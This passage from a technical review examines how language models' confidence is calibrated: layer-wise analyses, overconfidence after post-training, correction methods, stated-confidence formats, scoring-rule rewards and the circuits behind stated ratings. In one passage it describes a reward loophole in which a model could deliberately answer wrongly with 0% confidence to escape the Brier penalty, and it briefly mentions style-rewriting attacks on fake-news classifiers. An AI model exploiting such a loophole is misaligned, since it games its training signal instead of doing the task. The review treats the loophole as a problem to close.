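All these tests measured next-token prediction on ordinary text. They show that a model can adjust the sharpness of its token probabilities separately from its choice of token, but not how much these neurons contribute to the confidence in a customer-service answer.

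### Calibration from layer to layer

Other researchers have studied calibration across all of a model's layers. The usual tool is the logit lens, which takes the residual stream after an intermediate layer and passes it through the final normalisation and unembedding, as if the model had stopped there. Readings from early layers may be unreliable, because intermediate layers don't have to produce vectors that the unembedding can decode.

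Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, applied the logit lens to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In Phi-2, accuracy was near chance in the early layers, began to rise at about layer 22 and levelled off by about layer 26. The calibration error kept growing until about layer 28 and then fell over the last few layers, while accuracy hardly changed. Two Llama models and Mistral-7B showed similar trends. The researchers call this last stage a confidence correction phase, and it was clearest on knowledge questions. On reasoning tasks, accuracy rose more gradually, which made it hard to separate changes in calibration from changes in accuracy.

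Joshi and colleagues then averaged the directions in which Phi-2's residual stream moved during its last three layers. Adding a little more of this direction to the stream reduced calibration error without lowering accuracy. A direction computed from humanities questions also worked on other subjects and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but the method did not carry over to Mistral or Llama 2. The direction lay partly outside the null space, so entropy neurons are probably not the only mechanism that adjusts confidence.

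In the same study, the researchers removed the weakest 5%, 10% or 15% of the unembedding's directions. Calibration improved in some cases and worsened in others, with no clear pattern. This result doesn't count against entropy neurons, because the experiment didn't test the mechanism that Stolfo and colleagues described. Entropy neurons change the divisor in the normalisation, which comes before the unembedding, so trimming the unembedding leaves their effect in place.

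### What post-training changes

Post-training tends to make models overconfident. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) traced part of this change to the late layers. They put 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained version. They scored each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities and counted the wrong answers that scored at least 0.95.

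| Model | Wrong answers scoring 0.95 or more: base → post-trained | Share of answers scoring 0.95 or more that were right: base → post-trained | ECE: base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 96% → 75% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 97% → 74% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 97% → 89% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 97% → 89% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
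| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 96% → 77% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common, although the total number of errors rose by less than a quarter in every pair. The third column, calculated from the paper's counts, matters most to the retailer. If the retailer sent every answer scoring 0.95 or more straight to the customer, about 3 or 4 in 100 of those answers would be wrong with a base model, compared with 11 to 26 in 100 with a post-trained one. The post-trained models would also give two to four times as many answers a score that high.

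Chat formatting explains only part of the increase. When Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models the same plain prompts as the base models, the post-trained models still made confident errors 4.1 to 13.7 times as often. The exact ratios are uncertain because some counts in this test differ from those in the main results for the same models.

In Mistral-7B, the logit lens showed that the gap between the two highest logits stayed below about 0.3 through the first 26 of 32 layers, then grew to more than 4 within three layers. A gap of 0.3 means odds of about 1.3 to 1 between the two tokens, and a gap of 4 means odds of about 55 to 1. The gap changed in almost the same way for right and wrong answers. The final gaps had to be similar because the researchers had selected only answers with high final confidence, but the gaps in earlier layers didn't reveal the errors either. *On the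 Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* reports a similar pattern without that selection. Across five models and 12 datasets, the probability of the final token changed across the layers in largely the same way for certain and uncertain outputs.

When Mistral-7B was confidently wrong, the correct token was usually not a close second. It ranked first in only about 4% of cases and ended below 50th place in more than a third.

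Huang and colleagues blame the loss that preference training uses. For direct preference optimisation it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta \, \Delta r)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ is a positive constant (unrelated to the one in LayerNorm), and $\Delta r$ is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred reply than that of the rejected reply. The loss falls as $\Delta r$ grows and never reaches a minimum, so training always pushes $\Delta r$ higher, even if the model has no information about which reply is true.

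Their own experiments only partly support this explanation. One further round of preference training on an already post-trained Mistral-7B barely changed the number of confident errors, from 1,615 to 1,630. By the eighth round there were 2,409, but capping the gap reduced this to 1,559. The runaway growth therefore appeared only with much longer training, and the earlier stages of post-training may account for much of the original increase.

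Post-training doesn't seem to change a model's confidence by changing which neurons are entropy neurons. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and found largely the same entropy neurons in both. They concluded that these neurons do not explain the difference in confidence. However, the same neurons could still be more or less active after post-training.

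### Two kinds of drift

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways post-training disturbs confidence. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, they compared the option probabilities of a base model and its post-trained version at each layer. When the two models gave the same answer, their probabilities mostly matched across layers, and the post-trained model differed only in its higher final confidence. The researchers call this confidence drift or output drift. When the models gave different answers, their probabilities separated sharply at an intermediate layer, which the researchers call process drift.

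Their correction, first named Dual-Align and now DiCal, needs no graded answers. For confidence drift, it brings the post-trained model's final probabilities closer to the base model's. That would make little sense where the models disagree, because the base model's confidence is in a different answer. For process drift, DiCal instead measures how evenly the predicted token's logit is spread across the layers after the split, and moves that spread towards the base model's. The sharper the split on a question, the more weight this second part gets. Together, the two parts produce a single temperature for the final logits.

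| Model, on MMLU | ECE, uncorrected | ECE with DiCal | ECE with a temperature fitted to graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.7% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.8% | 5.2% | 5.2% |

Most of the improvement came from matching the layers. For the Llama model, matching final probabilities alone left the ECE at 10.3%, while matching the layers alone reduced it to 6.1%. But the layer analysis is used only to choose one temperature for all questions, so it can bring average confidence into line with accuracy but can't identify the answers that went wrong through process drift. It also requires the internal activations of both models, so a provider could use it but the retailer could not.

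### Switching off attention heads

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, tried to change the model's computation. Their method, CoCHI, first sorts a small sample of answers, typically fewer than 50, into four groups by whether the answer is right or wrong and whether confidence is above or below 0.5. For each group, it gives every attention head a setting between 0 (off) and 1 (on) and adjusts the settings to reproduce the model's own answers. It does this twice, once favouring turning heads off and once favouring leaving them on. CoCHI treats a head that stays on both times as supporting that group's answers.

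CoCHI then lists the heads that support confident errors and those that do not support confident right answers. For every question, it switches off the six to eight highest-scoring heads on the list. On MMLU, this gave slightly lower ECEs than temperature scaling: 0.060 against 0.066 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.049 against 0.057 for Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.085 against 0.090 for Mistral-7B. The gains were larger on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, where the ECEs were 0.037 to 0.038 with CoCHI and 0.056 to 0.060 with temperature scaling. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly, but the differences were often small compared with the variation between runs.

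The method does not isolate heads that produce only overconfidence. When Ren and colleagues switched off just the heads that supported confident errors, Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell from about 60% to 20%, which is below chance with four options, and its ECE rose to 0.47. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did about as much damage. At least some of the heads behind confident errors are probably also needed for right answers.

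### Sharpness and truth

How sharply a model's probability is concentrated on one token therefore depends partly on mechanisms that do not measure whether the answer is true. The GPT-2 entropy neuron responds to repetition, token-frequency neurons depend on how common words are, and preference training can widen the gaps between logits without adding knowledge. These mechanisms can still improve calibration on average, as the entropy neuron does when it limits the loss on confident mistakes. But they adjust confidence according to features of the text that only sometimes coincide with errors.

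For example, if the retailer's outdated 30-day return period is in the prompt, the model can copy it with a very high probability, and nothing in the last layers checks whether it is still in force. Writing style can also affect the probabilities. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) examines attacks on language models that judge whether news is fake. The attacks rewrite articles in another style without changing whether they are true.

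Other parts of the model may still contain information related to truth. Du and colleagues found a direction in the internal activations that separates true statements from false ones and is highly similar before and after post-training. Reading such a direction with a linear probe requires access to the activations. When a model states its confidence in words, those words pass through the same last layers, but the scale of these layers affects the probability of the token "80", not whether 80% is the right figure.

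## Confidence the model states in words or numbers

A company can ask any model to state its confidence in an answer, even a model that returns no logprobs. This adds only a few tokens to the reply. The stated confidence depends heavily on how the company asks and on how the provider trained the model.

### Forms of stated confidence

Stated confidence takes four main forms. The retailer might ask for them like this when a customer wants to know how long they have to return a coat:

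| Form | Example instruction | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "After your answer, give the probability (0 to 100) that it is correct." | 30 days. Confidence: 90 |
| Class | "After your answer, choose one: unlikely, about even, likely, almost certain." | 30 days. Almost certain |
| Distribution | "List every plausible answer with its probability. Include 'none of these'. The total must be 100%." | 30 days: 70%. 14 days: 20%. None of these: 10% |
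| Hedging | "Make clear in your answer how sure you are." | It's probably 30 days, but I'm not certain. |

The retailer can compare a percentage directly with a threshold. A class such as "almost certain" has no fixed value, so the retailer has to grade a sample of answers to find out how often the ones in that class are right. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses both forms, with one prompt for a class and another for a whole number from 0 to 100.

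A distribution makes the model consider alternatives before it settles on a number. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, compared it with a single percentage and with a request for the two best guesses and a probability for each. The two-guess format has the weakness that the probabilities can add up to more than 100%. With GPT-4.1, the distribution did best on both multiple-choice and open questions:

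| GPT-4.1 | ECE, multiple choice | AUROC, multiple choice | ECE, open questions | AUROC, open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single percentage | 0.263 | 0.648 | 0.277 | 0.679 |
| Two guesses | 0.178 | 0.734 | 0.186 | 0.705 |
| Distribution | 0.136 | 0.760 | 0.100 | 0.718 |

Much of this improvement comes from requiring the probabilities to add up to 100%. Without that requirement, GPT-4.1's expected calibration error (ECE) on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.136 to 0.223. Giving a distribution also improved smaller models' calibration, but it remained poor. On open questions, the ECE of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 0.630 with a single percentage to 0.331 with a distribution.

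Hedging is harder to test because the phrases have to be turned into numbers. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B to express its uncertainty in its answers, then had GPT-4o estimate the percentage each answer implied. Across five sets of questions, the average ECE was 0.191, compared with 0.277 when the same model stated a percentage. The average AUROC was slightly better too, at 0.624 compared with 0.592. The hedges were at least as informative as the stated percentages, but this result depends on how GPT-4o interpreted the hedges, and customers may interpret them differently.

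Letting a model reason first can matter as much as the form of its reply. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) found that the confidence percentages stated by DeepSeek-R1-32B, a reasoning model, had an AUROC of only 0.56 when it answered without reasoning, but 0.80 when it first reasoned for 100 to 500 tokens.

### Early work

Research on stated confidence began with models that are now several generations old. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. The trained model was reasonably well calibrated, even on types of question it had not seen in training, and its stated confidence did not simply reproduce information from its logits.

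*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested asking models to state their confidence as a number, without any special training. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), it found that the confidence stated by models trained with RLHF was better calibrated than their token probabilities. But *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested many ways of asking and found that models were still overconfident. A model could give one answer with 100% confidence and, when asked again, a different answer with 95%.

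### Sparse scores

Models asked for a percentage tend to use only a few round numbers. In an Amazon study, *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (the SST-2 test). The model used eight confidence values (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98) and gave exactly 95 for more than half of its answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern, with or without reasoning.

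Somewhat newer models also use only a fraction of the available confidence values. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. GPT-5.2 used 21 of the 101 possible values, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used 17. Gemini gave a confidence of 100 for 68.4% of its answers, but only 79% of those were right.

Changing the scale helps a little. Dai and Wang compared scales by metacognitive efficiency, a measure on which 1 means that the stated confidence captures all the information available for telling right answers from wrong ones. Moving from a 0–100 scale to a 0–20 scale raised GPT-5.2's efficiency from 0.92 to 0.95 and Gemini's from 0.74 to 0.79. When the scale started at 60, the models' ratings still clustered near the top. When Merdjanovska and colleagues tried a scale of 0 to 9, Qwen gave most answers an 8 or a 9.

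When a model gives only a few different confidence scores, a company has few thresholds to choose from. On SST-2, with one threshold, 23.6% of Qwen's answers went to a person and the rest were 97.9% accurate. With the next threshold up, 39.7% went to a person and the rest were 98.7% accurate. A company that wanted 98% accuracy would have to use the higher threshold, because the additional 16% of answers all had the same score.

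Sparsity can also distort published comparisons. Researchers often summarise an accuracy-rejection curve by the area under it. If they join the points with straight lines, they assume that accuracy rises smoothly between neighbouring thresholds, even though the scores allow no thresholds there. A stepped curve uses only the thresholds that the scores allow.

The choice between straight lines and steps can reverse a ranking. One method that Merdjanovska and colleagues tested asks for a label four times and uses the share of replies that agree as the score, which therefore has very few possible values. This method ranked first of five with straight lines, with an area of 0.808, and last with steps, at 0.683. The area for a single stated percentage fell from 0.758 to 0.713. The area for the label's token probability stayed at 0.723 because that score has many distinct values.

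### Averaging the digits

Merdjanovska and colleagues propose a remedy that uses the probabilities of the digits the model could have written:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{tens} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units} = d)$$

Suppose the model writes "95". If the tens digit had an 80% chance of being 9 and a 20% chance of being 8, it contributes 88. If the units digit had a 90% chance of being 5 and a 10% chance of being 0, it contributes 4.5. The score is then 92.5 instead of 95. The formula is an approximation, because the probabilities of the units digit depend on which tens digit the model wrote.

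On SST-2, this raised the number of distinct scores from 8 to 630. A company could then reach 98% accuracy by sending 28.1% of answers to a person instead of 39.7%.

That comparison makes the remedy look better than it is, because a company can also split a tied group at random. The study's figures imply that about 95% of the answers between the two thresholds were right. Sending a randomly chosen sixth or so of them to a person would bring the expected accuracy of all the answers not sent to a person to 98%. About 26% of all answers would then go to a person, slightly fewer than with the averaged digits. Averaging the digits mainly makes the scale finer. Across four datasets, it raised the average AUROC only from 0.661 to 0.670, and the ECE hardly changed (0.235 and 0.234).

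The remedy also needs token probabilities, which models such as GPT-6 Astra don't return. For these models, the retailer could ask the same question four times and average the stated percentages. In the Amazon study, this gave an area under the stepped curve of 0.734, compared with 0.736 for averaging the digits, but used four times as many tokens.

### Rewarding honest numbers

A developer can also train the model to state more accurate confidence figures, whereas changing the prompt or averaging the digits leaves the model unchanged. The training uses a reward that is highest on average, or a penalty that is lowest on average, when the stated confidence matches the probability that the answer is correct.

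Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right about a refund and states a confidence of $q$. Its expected Brier penalty is

$$0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2 = 0.21 + (q - 0.7)^2$$

If a model has a 70% chance of being right, its expected Brier score, the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), is 0.21 when it states 0.7, 0.27 when it states 0.95, and 0.30 when it states 1. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule because the expected penalty is lowest when the model states its actual chance of being right. Other penalties can seem reasonable but lack this property. With the absolute difference, for example, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for stating 0.7 and 0.30 for stating 1, so training would encourage overconfidence.

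On its own, the Brier score has a loophole. A model could deliberately give a wrong answer, state 0% confidence and pay no penalty. Damani and colleagues close it by adding a reward for being right:

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model's chance of being right is $p$ and it states $p$ as its confidence, its expected reward is $p^2$, so it earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, would not work here because it can favour deliberately wrong answers. With the same reward for being right, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and says so would expect −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

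### Results of training

Li, Wu and colleagues apply the Brier score directly to the model's probabilities for each number it could state. Their method, ConfTuner, minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=0}^{100} \pi_i\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability that the model writes the number $i$. The method needs to know only whether each answer was right, so nobody has to decide what the correct confidence would have been. Training took 2,000 questions and four minutes on four graphics processors. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, it cut Llama-3.1-8B's ECE from 0.480 to 0.041. Qwen2.5-7B improved much less, from 0.631 to 0.421.

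Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, which has the model write many answers and makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. They used a version of HotpotQA in which some questions lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them. The model learned to write an answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty, and finally a number for its confidence. Its ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.53 for the untrained model and 0.37 for a model rewarded only for right answers. The two trained models were about equally accurate (62% and 63%). Asking the other trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the change in reward.

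After this kind of training, calibration still depends on how the model states its confidence. Wang, Ma and Liu trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a similar reward, and its expected calibration error (ECE) on open questions was 0.254 when it gave a single percentage and 0.093 when it gave a distribution.

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B with a reward of $2q - q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, which is the formula above split into its two cases. Before training, the model's stated confidence averaged 87%, but only 35% of its answers were right, an overconfidence gap of 52.3 percentage points. Training reduced average confidence to 40% and the gap to 4.5 points, while accuracy rose slightly to 36%. Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 84% to 31%.

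The overall gap is small, but the gaps on individual datasets are larger. The paper's figures imply that the trained model's confidence averaged about 48% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, although 68% of its answers were right. On 2WikiMultihopQA, which requires combining facts from Wikipedia, its confidence averaged about 44%, but 28% of its answers were right. The trained model still used only seven confidence values.

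In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues trained the model to write a warning marker during its reasoning whenever a step seemed unreliable. They gave the largest reward to right answers without a marker and the largest penalty to wrong answers without one. Training raised the share of wrong answers with a marker from about 46% to 82%, but it also raised the share of right answers with one from about 3% to 36%. As a yes-or-no score, the marker had an AUROC of about 0.71 before training and 0.73 after, so the model mostly learned to use it more often. That could still suit a company for which a missed error is far worse than an unnecessary check.

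### The need for low-confidence examples

A calibration reward can lower ECE without making the confidence scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with the reward that Damani and colleagues used. ECE fell, but AUROC did not improve.

They trace the problem to the model's habits before training. In Qwen3-8B and two other models, fewer than 5% of answers had a stated confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning rewards only what the model actually writes, so if the model almost never writes "20%", it gets little chance to learn when 20% would be right. The researchers show that the training signal for each number is proportional to how often the model already uses it:

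$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the logit of the number $i$, $u_i$ is its expected reward and $J$ is the average reward over all the numbers. The trained model mostly moved probability between a few high values. From an easier set of mathematics problems to a harder one, its accuracy fell by 39 points but its average confidence by only 10. The same reward did raise AUROC in Damani and colleagues' experiment, possibly because they started from a base model rather than a finished reasoning model.

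Wang, Luo and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on example answers before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, a right answer gets a target of 80% and a wrong one gets 30%. They use equal numbers of examples at each target level and train the model to copy the reasoning only from right answers. This improved both calibration and discrimination with all five reinforcement learning methods they tested.

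*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that initially stated near-maximum confidence for 98% of its answers to trivia questions. Cacioli sampled ten of the model's answers to each of 2,000 questions and set the target confidence by how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, the registered plan kept only the questions on which its most common answer was right, which left the training data without low-confidence examples.

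The training lowered the model's accuracy on new trivia questions from 57% to 50% and the AUROC of its stated confidence from 0.554 to 0.509. The filter had removed nearly all the questions with low targets, so the model learned to state 95% confidence whatever the question. Under the rules Cacioli had registered in advance, this result meant the project should stop.

In a further test outside the registered plan, Cacioli removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled confidence targets stayed at chance. But accuracy was still only 50%, and the model almost always gave a confidence of 5% or 95%. About 22% of the answers rated 5% were right, compared with 77% of those rated 95%. The retailer could use these scores as a warning flag but not as probabilities.

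### Performance on new tasks

A retailer's questions will differ from the ones in any published training set. The next table shows how two of the methods performed on tasks similar to their training data and on new ones. The ConfTuner averages for new tasks are calculated from the paper's results on four datasets.

| Method and model | ECE, training task: before → after | ECE, new tasks: before → after | AUROC, new tasks: before → after |
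|---|---|---|---|
| ConfTuner, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| ConfTuner, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
| ConfTuner, Ministral-8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 | 0.52 → 0.65 |
| Calibration reward, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on HotpotQA | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
| Calibration reward, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on mathematics | 0.39 → 0.10 | 0.45 → 0.25 | 0.53 → 0.60 |

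Some of the improvement carries over in every case, but errors of 0.13 to 0.25 are too large for anyone to take the stated percentages literally. The gains also vary by dataset, which the averages don't show. ConfTuner cut Llama's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.190 to 0.039, but on StrategyQA, whose questions require unstated reasoning steps, only from 0.147 to 0.139. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains models on mathematics to state their confidence before and after reasoning, also improved calibration on science and trivia questions, but still describes calibration on new tasks as challenging.

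A company that can't retrain its provider's model could train a small open one to score the provider's answers. Li, Wu and colleagues trained a Llama model to score GPT-4o's answers. Over five datasets, its average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. The AUROC improved less, from 0.595 to 0.628. The company could train the small model on its own graded answers, which would avoid much of the problem of moving to new tasks.

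Training may also be better at teaching a model to recognise hard tasks than to recognise its own failed attempts. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, to state their chance of success. Early in a task, their AUROC for distinguishing tasks they would complete from those they would not rose from 0.825 to between 0.848 and 0.897, although only one version of the training gave a statistically significant gain. The researchers conclude that the agents improved at ranking tasks, not at judging individual attempts. If customer-service models behave the same way, training would help the retailer find the kinds of question its model handles badly, but would help less in catching occasional mistakes on easy questions.

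## How a model produces the confidence it states

When the retailer's model writes "30 days" and then "Confidence: 90", the same network produces both. Researchers have asked whether the model assesses its answer only when the prompt asks for a rating, or has already done so by the time it finishes writing the answer. They have also asked whether the 90 reflects only the probabilities of the answer's tokens or also depends on other information. If it reflected only those probabilities, a company with access to logprobs would gain nothing by asking for it.

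### Looking inside the model

To find out how a model produces its confidence ratings, researchers intervene in its activations and observe how the ratings change. In steering, they add a chosen direction to the residual stream at one position and layer, and check whether the output changes. In patching, they copy activations from one run of the model into another to find out which ones make the second run behave like the first. In attention blocking, they stop one token position from attending to another to find out how information moves between positions. Researchers also train linear probes to predict a property, such as correctness, from the activations. Because probing does not change the activations, it can show that they contain information about the property but not that the model uses it.

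### A judgement stored after the answer

The main experiments in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, a Google DeepMind paper, used trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. The researchers first collected the model's answers, then gave it a second prompt containing the question, its answer, a line break, a list of ten confidence classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and the word "Confidence" followed by a colon. The model had to reply with a class and no reasoning. Its ratings were fairly good, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

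The post-answer position is the line break just after the answer. At that point the model can attend only to earlier tokens, and none of them mention confidence, so any information about the answer's reliability encoded there must have formed before the model reached the request for a rating.

The researchers found a direction for steering by subtracting the average activations for 25 answers rated "No chance" from the average for 25 rated "Almost certain". All 50 answers were right, so the direction could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding this direction at the post-answer position raised the model's ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly at layers 21–25. Steering at the final colon, where the model produces its rating, worked best at layers 30–35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

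Patching gave a similar result. The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, which lowered the ratings to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at one position and one layer. At layer 25, restoring the post-answer position recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none.

These results leave open the possibility that the post-answer position holds only a copy of the answer, which the model judges later. The researchers tested this by replacing the activations at that position with those from the same position in another question, leaving the original question and answer unchanged. Activations from low-rated answers lowered the ratings of high-rated ones, and activations from high-rated answers raised the ratings of low-rated ones. Both shifts were larger than when the two answers had similar ratings.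 If the position held only the content of an answer, the swap should have disrupted the rating by about the same amount in each case. The effect peaked at layer 26, and again there was none at the next token. The swapped activations might carry something that only accompanies a low rating, such as a sign that the question is obscure, but the model evidently uses it to set the rating.

The researchers determined the order of the steps by blocking attention. For this test they used a much shorter prompt that asked for a single digit from 0 to 9, and they blocked each route over 12 consecutive layers at a time.

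| Blocked route | Layers with the largest effect | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Post-answer position reading the answer | 22–28 | about 20% |
| Final colon reading the post-answer position | 30–36 | about 21% |
| Final colon reading the question and answer | none | about 10%, the same as a control |

Gemma therefore seems to gather information about confidence from the answer tokens, store it at the post-answer position and retrieve it several layers later. It does not appear to go back to the question and answer when it writes the rating.

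Information about the answer can also reach the confidence rating without passing through the post-answer position. With the original, longer prompt, stopping the final colon from reading that position had no effect, probably because the information could still reach the colon through the instructions in between. Stopping every later token from reading the answer changed 70% of the ratings, and 40% still changed when only the post-answer position could read it.

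### Token probabilities explain little of the rating

To find out what the rating is based on, the researchers calculated six measures from the logprobs of each answer's tokens. These were the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together, they explained 10% of the variance in the ratings. Activations at the post-answer position explained a further 38%. The researchers conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, rather than just measuring how easily it produced the answer.

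The comparison favours the activations in two ways. The activations consist of thousands of numbers, against six for the logprobs. They also come from the run in which the model gave its rating, while the logprobs come from the earlier run in which it wrote the answer. The second difference probably doesn't matter much, because Gemma also rated its confidence during the earlier run, and the mean logprob explained even less of those ratings (4.9%, compared with 8.4% for the later ones).

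A separate test also suggests that stated confidence is not a readout of the answer's token probabilities. The model computes the probabilities of the answer's first token at the last token before the answer. If stated confidence were read from those probabilities, interfering at that position should change it, but steering, patching and ablation there had no effect. A probe could still predict some of the rating from that position, so the information was available, but the model did not seem to rely on it. The test covers only the first token's probabilities, and most answers had several tokens.

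The stated confidence drew on more information, but in the same experiments it predicted correctness slightly less well than the mean logprob did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

The post-answer position played the same role when the model rated its confidence from 0 to 100, when the questions were mathematical or multiple-choice, and when the model was Qwen2.5-7B. The results were less clear for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. Patching and swapping at the post-answer position changed its confidence ratings, but ablating the position did not, apparently because the reasoning trace contained the same information.

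The researchers list several limits. They kept the wording of each prompt fixed and did not test instructions to respond "confidently" or "uncertainly", which companies often use in some form to set a model's tone. They also did not identify the attention heads that retrieve the stored judgement, and they think other mechanisms may contribute to the rating.

### Information that the rating leaves out

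The stored judgement contains more information than the model's stated judgement. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B its own trivia answers and asked whether each was correct. The model labelled 98% of its right answers as correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

The researchers then tried to predict these yes-or-no verdicts. Token probabilities alone gave an AUROC of 0.668, and adding stated confidence raised it to 0.832. The best combination without activations also used whether the answer was right, and reached 0.908. A probe that read the activations at the post-answer position reached 0.986. The researchers therefore call stated confidence a partial and lossy readout of a richer signal.

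The probe's figure of 0.986 measures how well it predicts the model's verdict, not whether the answer is right, and the verdict misses two-thirds of the errors. Removing the post-answer activations alone had no effect on the verdicts. In the middle layers, removing both the post-answer activations and those at the last answer token disrupted the verdicts more than removing only those at the last answer token, so the two positions seem to hold overlapping information.

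### A circuit that raises stated confidence

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) investigates the source of overconfidence in two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models answered factual questions and then rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. To measure how strongly a model tended towards a high rating, the researchers subtracted the average logit for six low numbers from the average for six high ones.

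One study started with questions the model had answered wrongly, replaced its answer with the right one, and kept the cases in which this sharply lowered its confidence. It then traced which connections in the network accounted for the difference in confidence. Removing 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, reduced the model's bias towards high ratings by 74–79%. Most of the important components were in the middle and late layers, and they were largely the same across sets of questions.

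To find out why a right answer can lower a model's confidence, the researchers replaced Qwen's wrong answers with four kinds of substitute. In their example, the question is about Henry Feilden's occupation, and the model has answered "architect".

| Substitute | Example | Average change in the lean towards high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Right answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
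| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

All four lowered confidence by about the same amount, and tracing identified mostly the same components each time. The circuit seems to respond to whether the model chose the answer, and hardly at all to whether the answer is true.

This result comes from a selected group of cases. Zhao and colleagues also ran the tracing on wrong answers where substituting the correct answer had raised the model's confidence. None of the ten most important components for these answers was among the ten in the overconfidence circuit. The models may therefore have other components that respond to correctness, at least on some questions.

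Weakening the circuit improved calibration. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the best steering strength cut the ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. Ordinary recalibration can do at least as well. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to graded answers, reduced Llama's ECE on the same questions to 0.008.

The steering strength with the lowest ECE may also not be the most useful. When Zhao and colleagues increased the strength for Llama from 0.5 to 0.6, ECE fell from 0.063 to 0.020, but the Brier score rose from 0.146 to 0.161. The answers were the same at both strengths, so the confidence ratings probably became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The study reports no AUROCs that would confirm this.

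### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

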